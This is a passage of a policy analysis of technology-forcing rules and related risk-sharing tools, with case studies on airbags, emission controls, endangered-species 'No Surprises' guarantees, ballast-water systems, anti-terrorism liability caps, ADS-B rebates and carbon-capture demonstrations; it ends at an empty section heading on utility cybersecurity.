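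Johnson thinks carmakers were unlikely to have cleaned up their cars without the rule. In her account, engineers grudgingly added devices at first, then became interested in using computers to control combustion itself, which nobody had foreseen in 1970. Lee and colleagues report that their earlier research, which measured innovation by patents, found that the rule had stimulated new work on emission control. But an increase in patents doesn't show how much of the invention was useful.

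This is better evidence for forcing firms to build something than for requiring a measure whose effectiveness is unknown. A laboratory can measure exhaust emissions, which are almost exactly what the law was trying to reduce, so nobody had to wait for accidents to find out whether a converter worked. There was some doubt about emissions in ordinary use, because the EPA assumed that drivers would pay for the maintenance that kept emissions low, and the court saw little reason to believe they would. But the main question was whether carmakers could meet the limits.

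### Airbags

In 1969 the Department of Transportation proposed requiring cars to protect people in a crash without any action on their part. Most cars had seat belts, but only 25 to 30% of motorists wore them. The final rule of 1970 required this protection, known as a passive restraint, in front seats by July 1973 and in all seats by July 1974. The department expected carmakers to use airbags.

Ford and General Motors at first helped to develop airbags but later opposed a requirement, according to Albaum (2005) in *Safety Sells*. In *The Ability of Automakers to Introduce a Costly, Regulated New Technology*, Abeles (2004) lists obstacles including cost, lawsuits over injuries, doubts about reliability and cheaper alternatives. He adds that carmakers thought they could defeat the rule.

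In 1972 a federal appeals court ruled in *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* that the government could require technology that firms had yet to develop. But the court sent the department's rule back because it had not specified the crash-test dummy precisely enough for different laboratories to get the same result. A carmaker could not be sure of passing such a test, however good its airbags were. While the department worked on the problem, it tried the seat-belt interlock, but Congress soon put a stop to it.

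In 1976 the transportation secretary, William Coleman, decided against requiring passive restraints and instead negotiated a trial in which several carmakers would sell cars with them to ordinary buyers. The trial was meant to win public acceptance, and it would also have provided evidence from real crashes. But his successor, Brock Adams, thought it unnecessary. In 1977 he dropped it and ordered carmakers to start fitting passive restraints to all new cars in the early 1980s.

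In 1981, after a change of president, NHTSA repealed that order before it took effect. Most carmakers had planned to comply with automatic seat belts, which wrap around the occupant when the door closes. Owners could detach many of these belts and leave them detached, so NHTSA was no longer confident that the order would do much good. The Supreme Court overturned the repeal in 1983, in a case brought by the insurer State Farm. The Court held that if automatic belts were the problem, NHTSA should at least have considered requiring airbags instead.

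In 1984 the department issued a new rule requiring carmakers to fit passive restraints to 10% of their 1987 models, 25% of 1988 models, 40% of 1989 models and every car made after that. But the requirement would lapse if enough states made it compulsory to wear seat belts. This escape clause, which Albaum calls a trapdoor, gave carmakers a reason to lobby for belt laws and wait. Too few states passed adequate laws, so the requirement survived.

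The rule still let carmakers choose between airbags and automatic belts. The simplest automatic belts added about $40 to the cost of a car, compared with several hundred dollars for front airbags. *The U.S. Air Bag Regulations* (Nishida, 1996) reports that carmakers fitted automatic belts to about 27 million new cars between 1987 and 1994. To encourage airbags, the government did not require cars with a driver's airbag to have passive protection for the front passenger until September 1993.

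Buyer demand led most carmakers to install airbags before the law required them. By 1994, 84% of newly registered cars had at least a driver's airbag, although carmakers could still comply with belts alone. Congress had passed a law in 1991 requiring airbags for both front seats in every new car from September 1997 and in light trucks a year later.

It is hard to say how much credit the requirement deserves. Abeles found that Mercedes and Chrysler improved their reputations by introducing airbags early, and they might have introduced them early without a rule. But the requirement put airbags in millions of cars, where drivers could see that they worked. Albaum thinks this American experience created demand in Canada, Australia and much of Europe, where governments had not required airbags. He was a director of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which campaigned for airbags and supported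 his study, and he does not claim to be neutral.

### The harm that the test did not detect

The original standard required a crash test into a barrier at up to 30 mph, using a dummy 5 feet 9 inches tall. An airbag could pass that test without protecting anyone smaller. When passenger airbags became common in the 1990s, they injured and killed some children and small adults who were too close when the bag inflated. Carmakers, insurers and safety groups then urged parents to put children in the back seat and everyone to wear a seat belt. They also helped develop standards for less dangerous airbags.

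Experience also changed people's view of what airbags were for. The government had set out to protect people who refused to wear seat belts, and during most of the dispute both sides treated airbags as an alternative to belts. But a typical airbag inflates only once, and only in a frontal crash equivalent to hitting a barrier at about 12 mph or more, so it does nothing in a rollover or when a second car hits. Airbags worked best for people who also wore belts, and, as Nishida explains, experts came to see them as a supplement to belts.

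Critics could fairly cite the danger passenger airbags posed to children as a case for requiring proof first. The problem was how well airbags worked in real use, which a test with a single size of dummy could not measure. Coleman's trial might not have revealed the danger either, because few of the cars would have crashed with a child in the front seat, and a small number of deaths could easily have looked like bad luck. Tests with smaller dummies would have been cheaper and quicker. The long delay also did little to protect children, because nobody used it to set a standard that covered them before millions of cars had passenger airbags.

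### Why one rule worked sooner

Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, argue that the difference between airbags and catalytic converters was political, and that airbags were no more complex or costly to adopt. Cost figures give this some support. Emission controls added $300 to $500 to the cost of a car in a single year, both in 1975 and in the early 1980s, which is not far from the cost of front airbags in mass production.

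They put more weight on who could change the deadline. Congress had written the emission limits and dates into law, and beyond the one-year suspension only Congress could postpone them. The government could also fine a manufacturer up to $10,000 for every car it sold in breach of the limits. NHTSA had written the airbag rule itself and could delay or repeal it, so carmakers had good reason to keep fighting. (It has the same power over the automatic braking rule, and has proposed using it.)

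Lee and colleagues object that this explanation treats the two technologies as black boxes and assumes that both were ready once a carmaker had put them on sale, in 1973 for airbags and 1975 for converters. A device may still need years of joint work by carmakers and their suppliers before it is good enough for every car. The later injuries to children suggest that early airbags needed more work.

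Two other differences probably mattered. The EPA published its test procedure in June 1971, six months after Congress acted, while a court found the airbag test inadequate two years after the final rule. Carmakers could also meet the passive-restraint standard with cheap automatic belts, but no equally cheap device would have met the emission limits. Two cases are too few to show how much each difference contributed. The power to delay still seems important, because carmakers used it repeatedly.

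Even so, a fixed deadline would not necessarily have been better. If Congress had refused every postponement of the emission limits, some large carmakers might have had to stop production, and everyone knew Congress would not let that happen. The interim limits worked because they were difficult but possible to meet.

### Forecasts of cost

Arguments over unproven measures usually involve forecasts of cost as well as benefit. Chen and colleagues conclude that regulators tended to predict costs for emission controls that were too low, while the industry's predictions were too high, and the industry's errors were generally larger. Abeles found much the same for airbags. An article in Access Magazine puts carmakers' airbag estimates at about 2.5 times those of regulators and insurers, on average. It gives these figures in 2002 dollars:

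| | Cost or price per car |
|---|---|
| Range of forecasts, 1970s and early 1980s | $200 to $2,000 |
| Optional airbag on certain Fords, 1987–88 (about 13,000 sold) | $1,233 |
| Driver's airbag on a 2000 Ford Taurus, at 250,000 a year | about $190 |

The second figure is a price to the customer and the third is a cost of production, so the fall was less steep than it looks. Doubling the production cost to allow for markup gives about $380, which is still less than a third of the earlier price. Ford also said it lost a lot of money on the early airbags.

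Most of the gap between forecasts came from assumptions about volume. Abeles says carmakers sometimes inflated their estimates on purpose, by assuming they would make few airbags and by spreading development costs in unusual ways. But low volume is a reasonable assumption for an expensive option that few people want. It becomes unreasonable when the government requires the device in every car, and that requirement lowers the cost of each device by raising the volume. So an honest estimate of what a device costs today may be a poor guide to what it would cost under a rule.

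Costs also fell because engineers improved their designs. Emission controls on a 1981 car cost between $875 and $1,350 in 2002 dollars, and the cost fell gradually until the next round of stricter limits in the 1990s. Access Magazine reports that by 2001, safety and emission rules together had added between $2,500 and $4,020 to the price of an average new car, which was $21,600. It finds that nearly all studies estimate benefits well above this added cost.

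These sources offer less independent support than they seem to. All three come from one project at the University of California, Davis. The state's air-pollution regulator paid for the project while preparing new rules for cars. Carmakers also keep their costs secret, so the "actual" costs are estimates.

The comparison may be unfair to the industry in another way. Carmakers made many of their forecasts about the emission limits that Congress had set for 1975 and 1976. The cars they sold in those years had to meet much weaker limits, and engineers had several more years of experience by the time the original limits took effect. When a government relaxes a rule because it looks too expensive, no one can tell from the eventual cost whether the warnings about the original rule were wrong.

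### Arguing from famous successes

Lee and colleagues mention other technology-forcing rules that worked. Bans on chlorofluorocarbons, the gases in aerosol cans that damaged the ozone layer, led firms to develop new propellants and pumps that were cheaper than the old ones. Limits on sulfur from coal-fired power stations led to better scrubbers, the devices that remove sulfur from the smoke. According to Johnson, scrubbers that removed around 90% or more were commercially viable by about 1980. In 1976 the Supreme Court upheld states' power to set limits that factories and power stations could not meet with existing technology.

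But people tend to remember and study rules that produced a useful technology more than unsuccessful ones, such as the seat-belt interlock rule and the repealed requirement for ECP brakes. If writers draw their examples mainly from rules that survived, technology forcing will look more reliable than it is.

The record of cost forecasts has the same bias. Researchers can compare a forecast with the outcome only if firms had to comply. Governments are more likely to drop a rule when its costs turn out to be high, so the comparison may leave out cases in which the industry's warnings were right. But exaggerated warnings may also have stopped rules that would have been cheap, as nearly happened with airbags in 1981, and leaving out those cases could bias the comparison in the opposite direction.

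A fairer test would follow every technology-forcing rule from its announcement, including those that governments later weakened or withdrew. Researchers would also need to compare each forecast with the cost of the standard it was made for, and count any harm the original test missed.

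## Guarantees against loss if the measure fails

A firm that adopts an unproven safety measure may have to pay again if it fails, because the government may demand a better one and people harmed by the failure may sue. Governments have offered guarantees against such losses. The United States promised landowners who protect endangered species that it would not require more of them if their plans proved inadequate. Maritime regulators promised not to punish shipowners who installed equipment early if it later performed badly. A US law caps the liability of companies that make anti-terrorism technology.

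### No further demands on landowners

The Endangered Species Act of 1973 makes it illegal to kill or harm a listed animal, and regulators have treated some destruction of its habitat as harm. In 1982 Congress allowed permits for landowners whose lawful work, such as logging or building, causes such harm. To get a permit, the owner must write and pay for a habitat conservation plan, which reduces the harm and makes up for it as far as practicable. An owner might stop logging in the nesting season, for example, or buy habitat elsewhere. The permitted harm must not appreciably reduce the species' chances of survival and recovery.

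These plans can last for decades, and biologists may discover after a few years that one isn't working. Landowners feared that the government would then require more land or money from them. In August 1994, Interior Secretary Bruce Babbitt announced a policy called "No Surprises" to reassure them. "We're telling landowners that a deal is a deal," he said in a press release from the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (1994).

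The policy became a formal rule four years later. In the *Habitat Conservation Plan Assurances ("No Surprises") Rule* (1998), the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service and National Marine Fisheries Service promised not to require more land, water or money from a permit holder, or place new limits on the use of natural resources, for a species that the plan adequately covered. This applied even if unforeseen events showed that the species needed more help. The agencies could still change how an owner carried out the plan if the change cost nothing extra. For example, if a plan combined predator control with captive breeding and one proved much more effective, they could ask the owner to do more of it and less of the other.

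The guarantee covered only events that nobody could reasonably have anticipated. Owners had to plan and pay for foreseeable events, including the natural disasters that normally occur in an area. Agencies that called an event unforeseen had to prove it with the best available data. Owners also had to carry out the plan in full, and would lose the guarantee if they failed to fund a major part of it.

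When a plan failed for unforeseen reasons, responsibility for further protection passed mostly to the government, but Congress set aside no money for it. Critics said the agencies could not afford the promise. The agencies replied that they could use federal land, exchange land or work with states and charities, and that this duty depended on yearly budgets just as all their enforcement of the Endangered Species Act did. This answer is weak because, in a budget shortage, the species would bear the loss while the landowner stayed protected.

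### Did the guarantee persuade landowners?

The government issued 14 permits in the first decade after the 1982 law. Between 1994 and 2002 it issued 379 with No Surprises guarantees, covering about 30 million acres and more than 200 species, according to *Spirit of the Sage Council v. Kempthorne* (Sullivan, 2007), a federal judge's ruling on the policy. The agencies credited the guarantee with much of the increase. In a later public consultation, most people on both sides of the dispute agreed.

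The numbers alone don't show that the guarantee caused the increase. The government was also promoting the plans in other ways, and many of the plans were small. More than 70 of the first 208 concerned a single species, the golden-cheeked warbler, in one Texas county. In June 2004, while a court order barred new guarantees, the government approved a large plan without one, covering 1 million acres and 146 species in western Riverside County, California. But the California Planning & Development Report notes that officials could add the guarantee later, so the county may have expected to get it.

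The agencies had a good reason to want more plans. More than half of listed species had at least 80% of their habitat on nonfederal land, where enforcement was rare. Sullivan cites a count of only eight successful prosecutions for destroying habitat between 1988 and 1993. A landowner who did nothing for a species ran little risk of punishment, so a mediocre plan may have been better for wildlife than no plan.

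### The evidence behind the plans

Between 1997 and 1999 the ecologist Peter Kareiva led a review of these plans by 119 researchers, mostly graduate students, at eight universities. He described the results at a U.S. Senate hearing, whose record includes the full study. The team collected basic facts about 208 plans and examined 43 in detail, reading the supporting documents and the relevant scientific literature.

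It found that plans often relied on "unproven" measures. The researchers rated the evidence for each type of measure from 0 (no data) to 3 (ample evidence that it would probably work), and no type averaged more than 2. Buying land and avoiding harm scored relatively well. Moving animals to a new site often had little evidence to support it. Habitat banks, which let a developer pay into a fund for buying land, had one of the lowest scores, yet plans that used them tended to rely on them heavily.

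The plan addressed the main threat for 85% of the species, but did so adequately for only 57%. The owner could often start before anyone knew whether the protection would work. For 23% of species, the harm came before the measures meant to compensate for it.

Only 22 of the 43 plans clearly described how the results would be monitored, and only seven had monitoring good enough to judge whether the plan had succeeded. The researchers counted only what the documents described, so some owners may have done more on the ground. They also chose the plans to cover a wide range rather than at random, so the proportions may not hold for all plans. They did not assess whether the species were recovering, because most plans were too new.

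Kareiva did not blame the agencies, which he thought were generally making good use of poor data. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service welcomed the study and said it had already adopted many of the recommendations in new plans.

Later evidence on outcomes is more encouraging. *Resource economists find conservation plans contribute to species recovery*, a post on the law blog Endangered Species Law and Policy, quotes a 2012 study by Christian Langpap and Joe Kerkvliet that found the plans had a significant positive effect on recovery. This supports the plans more than the guarantee. To judge the guarantee, researchers would need to know which plans landowners would have refused without it, and how much more the landowners who signed would have done if it had not been offered.

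### The lawsuits

Environmental and Native American groups fought the policy in court for about a decade. They first sued in 1996, arguing that the government had adopted it without proper public consultation. To settle the case, the agencies agreed to consult the public on a formal rule. They received more than 800 comments and issued the rule anyway, and the groups sued again in July 1998.

An older regulation let the government cancel a permit if the permitted activity would hinder the maintenance or recovery of the local population. In 1999 the Fish and Wildlife Service narrowed this test. If the holder followed the permit's terms, the agency would cancel it only if the activity threatened the species as a whole. Judge Emmet Sullivan struck down the change in December 2003 because the agency had again failed to consult the public properly. In June 2004 he barred new guarantees until it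 had done so.

The agency readopted the test that December with little change. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, in *Endangered Species Act Incidental Take Permit Revocation Regulations* (2004), explained that it would first try to rescue the species at public expense and would cancel a permit only as a last resort. The guarantee therefore protected landowners against higher costs, but even those who had done everything right still faced a small risk of losing the permit and having to stop work.

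Sullivan upheld both rules in 2007. He held that the law requires an owner only to limit the harm to a species and make up for it as far as practicable, rejecting the groups' argument that a "conservation" plan must help the species recover. He also thought it rational to offer landowners an incentive when prosecutions were so rare. He did not decide whether the guarantee was good for wildlife.

### Adaptive management and the loss of learning

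The agencies dealt with scientific uncertainty mainly through adaptive management, in which the plan sets out in advance how the owner will respond to new evidence. For example, a logging company might agree to leave wider strips of forest along streams if the water is still too warm for fish after five years. The company knows the most it could have to do, and the government can ask for wider strips without breaking its promise. Like the refund in the earlier hypothetical example, this works only if the parties agree beforehand on what counts as failure.

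In 2000 the agencies published guidance, known as the Five Point Policy, in which they told applicants to set biological goals, monitor the results and include enough flexibility to deal with uncertainty. A long permit would normally need a thorough adaptive plan and little remaining doubt about the biology. If an owner later refused to make an agreed change, the Fish and Wildlife Service could suspend the permit, and cancel it if the owner did not fix the problem within 60 days.

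Adaptive management seems to be associated with better monitoring. In the 1999 study, 88% of the plans that provided for it had a clear monitoring program, compared with less than 30% of the others. But most plans did not provide for it, and very few of those that did had a procedure likely to detect failure.

The guarantee may weaken both the owner's and the government's reasons to check whether the plan is working. Once a permit is in force, the owner gains little from discovering that the plan is failing, since any further help is the government's job. If the failure is serious enough, the owner could even lose the permit. The government also has a financial reason not to look too closely, because it would have to pay for a rescue. Economists call it moral hazard when protection against a loss makes people less careful to avoid it.

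The groups that sued pointed to another moral hazard. Because the guarantee covers whatever a plan did not foresee, an applicant might benefit from leaving out a foreseeable problem. The agencies replied that they could reject an incomplete application. That safeguard works only if officials know enough about the species to notice what is missing, and the 1999 study found that basic data were often unavailable.

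Monitoring was still hard to assess a quarter of a century later. *Habitat conservation plans under the endangered species act* (Harl, Madden and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the program's first three decades, looking at 629 plans that covered 748 species. So many required documents were missing that the review could not properly measure the program's effect or the quality of its monitoring. Nobody can say how much of this is due to the guarantee, since poor record-keeping and small budgets would have the same result. But a government that takes on the risk of failure should at least require the records that would reveal it.

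### No penalty for early ballast-water systems

Ships carry water in their tanks to stay stable, and pump it out when they load cargo. The water may contain animals, plants and microbes from a distant port, some of which become pests. In February 2004, members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a convention to limit the spread of these organisms. It required ships to eventually meet a discharge standard. For organisms at least 50 micrometres across, the standard is fewer than ten viable ones per cubic metre of water. Most ships would need a treatment system, which typically filters the water and then disinfects it with ultraviolet light or chemicals.

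Few such systems existed in 2004, so this was a technology-forcing rule. The convention originally set deadlines between 2009 and 2016, but it needed enough countries to ratify it and did not take effect until September 2017. The IMO then gave existing ships until a scheduled survey between September 2019 and September 2024 to comply. Ships built after the convention took effect had to comply from the start.

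Shipowners doubted whether the systems worked. Governments approved a model after tests on land and on a ship, a process called type approval, but the early guidelines did not require tests across the full range of water that ships encounter. A system could pass and then work poorly in a muddy river or a very cold port. An owner could spend more than a million dollars on an approved system, run it correctly and still break the law. The doubts also gave owners a reason to delay, since they could buy a better model later.

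The US Coast Guard had tried to make early adoption safer with its Shipboard Technology Evaluation Program, which began in 2004. Owners who installed a promising experimental system could use it instead of exchanging ballast water at sea, the usual precaution, and could keep using it for a period after the United States set a discharge standard. In return, they had to arrange scientific tests on board and report the results. The convention similarly gives ships in an approved trial five extra years to meet its standard.

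In trials like these, owners get legal protection in exchange for evidence, so regulators should learn more than they would from a simple exemption. But the owner has to pay for the testing and put up with it while the ship is working, and few owners joined the American program.

In 2014 the IMO made a broader promise, agreeing that governments should not penalize owners who had installed approved systems before it tightened the testing guidelines. The new guidelines, adopted in 2016, required tests in fresh, brackish and sea water and addressed a wide range of temperatures. Owners could keep their older systems if they maintained and operated them properly.

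In 2017 the IMO added an experience-building phase to its ballast-water convention, during which governments would collect data on how treatment systems performed and use it to revise the convention. During this phase, ports were not supposed to penalize a ship solely because its treated water exceeded the limit, if the ship had an approved system that was correctly installed and maintained and the crew followed the ship's ballast-water plan. Ports could still stop a discharge that threatened the environment.

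The shipowners' objection seems to have had some merit. When scientists sampled ships arriving in Canada in the early years, a large share of the treated discharges still contained more of the larger organisms than the standard allowed. The systems may still have helped, since a ship can exceed the limit and release far fewer organisms than it would without treatment. Poor maintenance and difficult water may also explain some of the failures. Even so, type approval was a poor guide to whether a ship would meet the standard in service.

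Owners can lose the protection if they don't maintain their systems properly, which limits moral hazard. But an owner who suspects that a well-maintained system doesn't work still has little reason to replace it. Fisheries, water companies and coastal communities bear the losses from any organisms that escape, and the IMO set up no fund to compensate them. Owners who don't fear a fine do have less reason to object to sampling, so the protection may have helped regulators learn. However, governments submitted data voluntarily, and the results may not represent the world's fleet.

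The promise also did not apply in American waters, because the United States never joined the convention. A 2012 Coast Guard rule let ships use many foreign-approved systems for up to five years after their compliance date, but required a system with American approval after that. The Coast Guard did not approve its first system until December 2016, when dozens already had approval elsewhere. An owner who had installed a system early might therefore have had to buy a second one.

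One obstacle was that regulators defined success differently. Ultraviolet light can leave an organism alive but unable to reproduce. The IMO's standard counts only viable organisms, but the Coast Guard counted all living ones, and in 2015 it rejected a test based on whether they could reproduce. A treatment system could therefore meet the IMO's standard and fail the Coast Guard's. A guarantee is worth much less to a shipowner who trades worldwide if an important country can ignore it.

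### A limit on liability for anti-terrorism technology

After the attacks of September 2001, some companies worried that selling security equipment could ruin them, because a scanner that missed one bomb might lead to claims far larger than the company's value. Congress responded with the SAFETY Act of 2002, which limits such claims for technologies approved by the Department of Homeland Security, including services such as security guards and screening procedures. The law does not require anyone to buy or sell these technologies. Its guarantee therefore applies to firms that offer an unproven measure voluntarily, so it is weaker evidence of how firms respond when they have no choice.

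The basic level of protection, called designation, caps the seller's liability at the amount of insurance the department requires it to carry. The department must not require so much insurance that the premiums would unreasonably distort the product's price. Victims have to sue in federal court and cannot win punitive damages. They can sue only the seller, which also protects its customers and suppliers.

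A higher level, called certification, gives the seller a presumption that it is not liable at all. Victims can overcome that presumption only by proving that the seller committed fraud or willful misconduct when it gave information to the department. Before certifying a technology, the department must review whether it performs as intended, meets the seller's specifications and is safe to use.

Another designation covers promising technologies that are still being tested. It caps a company's liability while the company tries its product in real conditions, normally for no more than three years. This resembles the Coast Guard's program for experimental ballast systems. A temporary designation suits an unproven measure better than permanent protection would, because the company can gather evidence without risking bankruptcy but cannot rely on it indefinitely.

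To keep the protection, a seller must maintain its insurance and tell the department about significant changes to the technology. If the technology fails in an attack, the insurer pays up to the cap. The law creates no public fund for losses above the cap, so victims bear them unless they have other insurance or Congress decides to help. The government can offer this guarantee at little expense because it leaves those losses to people who had no say in the arrangement.

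A cap on liability can discourage care. Suppose a failed scanner would cause $500 million of harm, and the seller's liability is capped at $50 million. Another round of testing would cost $2 million and reduce the chance of failure from 3% to 2%. The testing would prevent $5 million of harm on average, which is more than it costs. But it would save the seller and its insurer only $500,000, so they would skip it unless the department or a customer insisted. Certification weakens the incentive further, because the seller may owe nothing.

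The department's review is meant to replace some of the caution that lawsuits would otherwise encourage. The review works best before approval, when the seller has to show that the technology is useful. After approval, attacks are too rare to reveal much about how well the technology works. The department also keeps application data confidential to protect trade secrets, which makes it hard for outsiders to check the evidence. Lawsuits can force companies to disclose what they knew about a product's faults, so a law that discourages lawsuits prevents some of these disclosures.

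Courts have hardly tested the protection. The best-known attempt to use it followed the October 2017 shooting at a Las Vegas concert, when a gunman firing from a hotel owned by MGM Resorts killed 60 people. The concert's security contractor had a certified service, and MGM argued that this protected it as a customer. In 2018 MGM sued more than a thousand victims, asking federal courts to declare that it was not liable. Lawyers for the victims replied that the secretary of homeland security had never declared the shooting an act of terrorism, a step the law requires for the protection to apply. They also argued that the contractor's certification did not cover security at the hotel.

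MGM settled with the victims for up to $800 million before any court decided these questions. The size of the settlement suggests that the company did not want to rely on the law alone, though it was also insured and had a reputation to protect. The guarantee gives firms only limited certainty because it depends on a political decision after an attack and on legal terms that no judge has interpreted.

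## Public money for a required measure

Unlike most guarantees, cost-sharing helps the firm even if the measure works. A grant provides money up front, while a rebate is paid after installation. With a rebate, the firm has to find the cash first, but the government spends nothing on projects that firms abandon. A loan spreads the cost over several years.

With a loan guarantee, the government promises to repay a private lender if the borrower defaults. This makes borrowing cheaper, but the firm still owes the money if the measure turns out to be useless. Companies whose prices the state regulates, such as electric utilities, can often recover the cost from their customers. Governments sometimes combine forms of support. American commuter railroads, for example, received both federal grants and loans for positive train control, which stops a train automatically if the driver misses a signal.

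Governments also pay for demonstrations, in which a firm builds the first full-size version of a technology so that others can learn whether it works and what it costs. Demonstration funding pays for evidence, while most rebates and grants pay for installation. A government that pays half the price of 10,000 devices and asks only for receipts will know how many devices firms bought, but not how well they work. It could learn more by paying the full price of a few hundred devices and comparing those sites with similar ones that do not have them.

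Firms tend to spend too little on evidence, because a good test also helps rivals who did not pay for it. Congress wanted a full-scale test of ECP brakes, for example, but it was so expensive that no single railroad had much reason to fund it. Governments that give AI safety researchers free computing time are also paying for evidence.

### Aircraft that broadcast their position

In 2010 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required most aircraft in busy American airspace to carry ADS-B Out by 1 January 2020. This equipment uses satellites to determine an aircraft's position and broadcasts it about once a second, so controllers can track the aircraft more accurately than with radar.

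Around 2000, the FAA's Capstone project had already equipped commercial aircraft in southwestern Alaska to broadcast their positions, at public expense. Accidents among those aircraft fell, but the equipment also included a map display that warned of high ground, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from broadcasting positions.

Operators objected that they would have to pay long before they benefited, because the FAA first had to build a network of ground stations and change how controllers worked. An aircraft with only ADS-B Out also mainly helps others see it, so its owner depends on others to equip too. The FAA partly agreed, and its deputy administrator said in General Aviation News (2016) that the full benefits required every aircraft in the affected airspace to have the equipment.

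In an invented example, the equipment costs $5,000 and is worth $10,000 to each owner if every aircraft has it, but proportionally less if fewer do. When a fifth of aircraft have it, it is worth $2,000, so the next owner loses $3,000 by installing it. No owner gains by installing it until half the fleet has it. A firm deadline solves this because each owner can expect the others to comply. A $500 subsidy does much less, because owners would still wait until 45% of the fleet had the equipment.

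In February 2012 Congress let the FAA guarantee loans for the new equipment. The program had to rely on private capital as far as possible, and the FAA held a public meeting that May on how to design it, according to the agency's *Sec. 221 Public Private Partnerships Public Meeting*. An investment fund hoped to use $100 million to raise $1 billion for upgrades and was negotiating its first contracts with airlines, according to Inside GNSS's *NextGen Equipage Fund Takes Off While FAA Works to Cut Program Delays*. But in July 2014 a congressman was still pressing the FAA to set up the guarantees, which could cover up to 90% of a loan, according to the aviation news service AIN (2014).

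A related fund offered loans to owners of small aircraft. AIN's *NextGen GA Fund Offers Money For Avionics Upgrades* (2014) puts the minimum loan at $10,000, which was more than many owners of cheap aircraft needed to borrow for ADS-B Out alone. Cheaper credit also did little to address the operators' objection, since they would still be repaying the loan before the system was fully useful. Deferring repayment until the ground system worked would have addressed it better.

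### What the rebates bought

In September 2016 the FAA began offering $500 rebates to owners of small single-engine aircraft who installed the required equipment. The program's $10 million budget was enough for 20,000 aircraft, an eighth of the 160,000 that the agency thought might still need equipping. According to AOPA, the aircraft owners' association, the rebate was meant to persuade owners of cheaper aircraft to install the equipment early, so that repair shops would not face a rush before the deadline.

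Aircraft owners reserved 2,360 FAA rebates for ADS-B equipment in the first two weeks, but the pace soon slowed. By April 2017 the FAA had processed 5,008 of a projected 12,000 reservations, and 1,064 had expired unused, according to AVweb's *ADS-B Rebate Requests Stall*. The first round ended that September with almost half the money unspent. The agency offered the remaining 9,792 rebates in October 2018 (FAA, 2019) and had issued them all a year later.

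It is tempting to credit the program with 20,000 installations, but some of those owners would have installed the equipment anyway. Economists use the word additionality for the share of subsidised activity that would not have happened without the subsidy. The public cost of each extra installation is:

cost per extra installation = subsidy ÷ share of recipients who would not otherwise have installed

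For 20,000 rebates of $500, the result depends heavily on that share:

| Recipients who would have installed anyway | Extra installations | Public cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | $500 |
| 50% | 10,000 | $1,000 |
| 80% | 4,000 | $2,500 |
| 95% | 1,000 | $10,000 |

In the last row, if the government had known which owners needed persuading, it could have bought them the equipment outright and probably saved money.

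When a measure is compulsory, a subsidy mostly changes when people adopt it, because nearly all of them must do so eventually. Suppose that 80% of recipients of a $500 rebate would have installed ADS-B Out at the same time without it, and the other 20% installed it two years earlier than planned. The government then paid $2,500 for each early installation, or $1,250 per extra year of use. That may be worthwhile if early installations shorten the queue at repair shops for owners who install later.

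Uptake figures don't measure how many owners the rebate persuaded to equip. The burst of reservations in the first two weeks suggests that many early claimants had already decided to. In May 2019, when fewer than 1,000 rebates remained, claims jumped from about 70 a day to 150. By then, owners who wanted to keep flying in the affected airspace had less than eight months to comply, so the rebate probably had little effect on whether they complied.

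The FAA kept the deadline, and the requirement took effect in January 2020. A full count of equipped aircraft on that date would not isolate the rebate's effect, because the deadline also gave owners a reason to comply. Some owners also flew only where the rule did not apply. To measure that effect, the FAA could have offered the rebate to a random half of eligible owners for the first six months and compared the two groups.

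### Demonstrations of carbon capture

The American government's clean-coal program paid for evidence before there was any requirement to install the technology. Carbon capture equipment separates carbon dioxide from the exhaust of a power station or factory so that the operator can store it underground. From 2009 the Department of Energy chose 11 large projects to show that this could work commercially. GAO's *Carbon Capture and Storage* (2021), an audit of the program, gives these results:

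| | Coal projects | Other industrial projects |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | 8 | 3 |
| Built | 1 | 2 |
| Withdrawn by the company | 3 | 1 |
| Ended by the department | 4 | 0 |
| Department's spending | $684 million | $438 million |
| Average expected budget, public and private | over $1.4 billion | about $360 million |

The department spent nearly $472 million of the coal money on four projects that the companies never built, almost $300 million more than it had planned to spend on their early stages. It had meant to release money only as projects reached agreed milestones, but its senior leaders told staff to keep supporting projects that had missed them. Much of the money came from a stimulus program and would expire in 2015, so officials wanted to spend it quickly. They negotiated the coal agreements in less than three months, although such talks can take up to a year.

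The department was more careful with the industrial projects, paying 13 companies for further design work before choosing three for full funding. That probably helped, but the industrial projects also cost much less and did not have to sell electricity in competition with natural gas, which had become cheap. Three projects are too few to show how much the selection process mattered.

Petra Nova in Texas, the one coal project that the department helped to build, began operating around the start of 2017. It sent its carbon dioxide to an oil field, where the gas helped to push out more oil. It shut down when oil prices collapsed in 2020 and restarted in 2023. The project showed that a company could build and run the equipment at a large power station, but that the business depended on the price of oil.

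The other coal projects produced much less evidence. Officials and companies told the auditors that the technical problems could be solved and that the projects had stopped for economic reasons. American Electric Power withdrew partly because Congress had not passed the emissions limits it had expected. This fits the argument that firms will not develop a measure that nobody will require. The department was willing to pay up to half the cost of a coal project, but that was not enough for a company that saw no market for the technology afterwards.

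Congress had seen similar failures before. A 2005 provision in the U.S. Code ordered the department to explain how its new coal program would avoid the problems of an earlier one, including unspent funds and projects that failed financially. According to GAO, by early 2026 the department had still not fully carried out the auditors' recommendations to choose projects in stages and hold them to their budgets.

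### When a subsidised plant counts as proof

The Clean Air Act lets the EPA base its limits for new power stations on technology that is "adequately demonstrated". In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress added that a technology's use at a plant subsidised under the 2005 act is not enough on its own to meet this test.

There are good reasons for such a provision. A subsidised plant can show that the equipment works, but not that a firm could afford it without help. Companies might also refuse to take part in demonstrations if one success could lead the government to require the technology everywhere.

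The wording became important in 2013, when the EPA proposed that new coal plants should capture part of their carbon dioxide. Members of a House committee claimed that the 2005 act barred the agency from considering subsidised projects. Environmental Defense Fund's *Response to House Committee Letter on EPAct* (2013) argues that the agency may not rely on such projects alone but may consider them alongside other evidence. In *Read My Lips*, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, defended a similar reading of a parallel clause on tax credits.

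The environmentalists' reading fits the word "solely" better. It also makes more practical sense, because a complete ban would force the government to ignore evidence its own taxpayers had funded. An agency could use a subsidised plant to show how much carbon dioxide the equipment captures, then use suppliers' prices to estimate the cost without a subsidy. In its final rule of 2015, the EPA relied mainly on Boundary Dam, a power station in Canada. The American provision did not apply to that plant because its public money came from the Canadian government.

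### Cybersecurity at electric utilities

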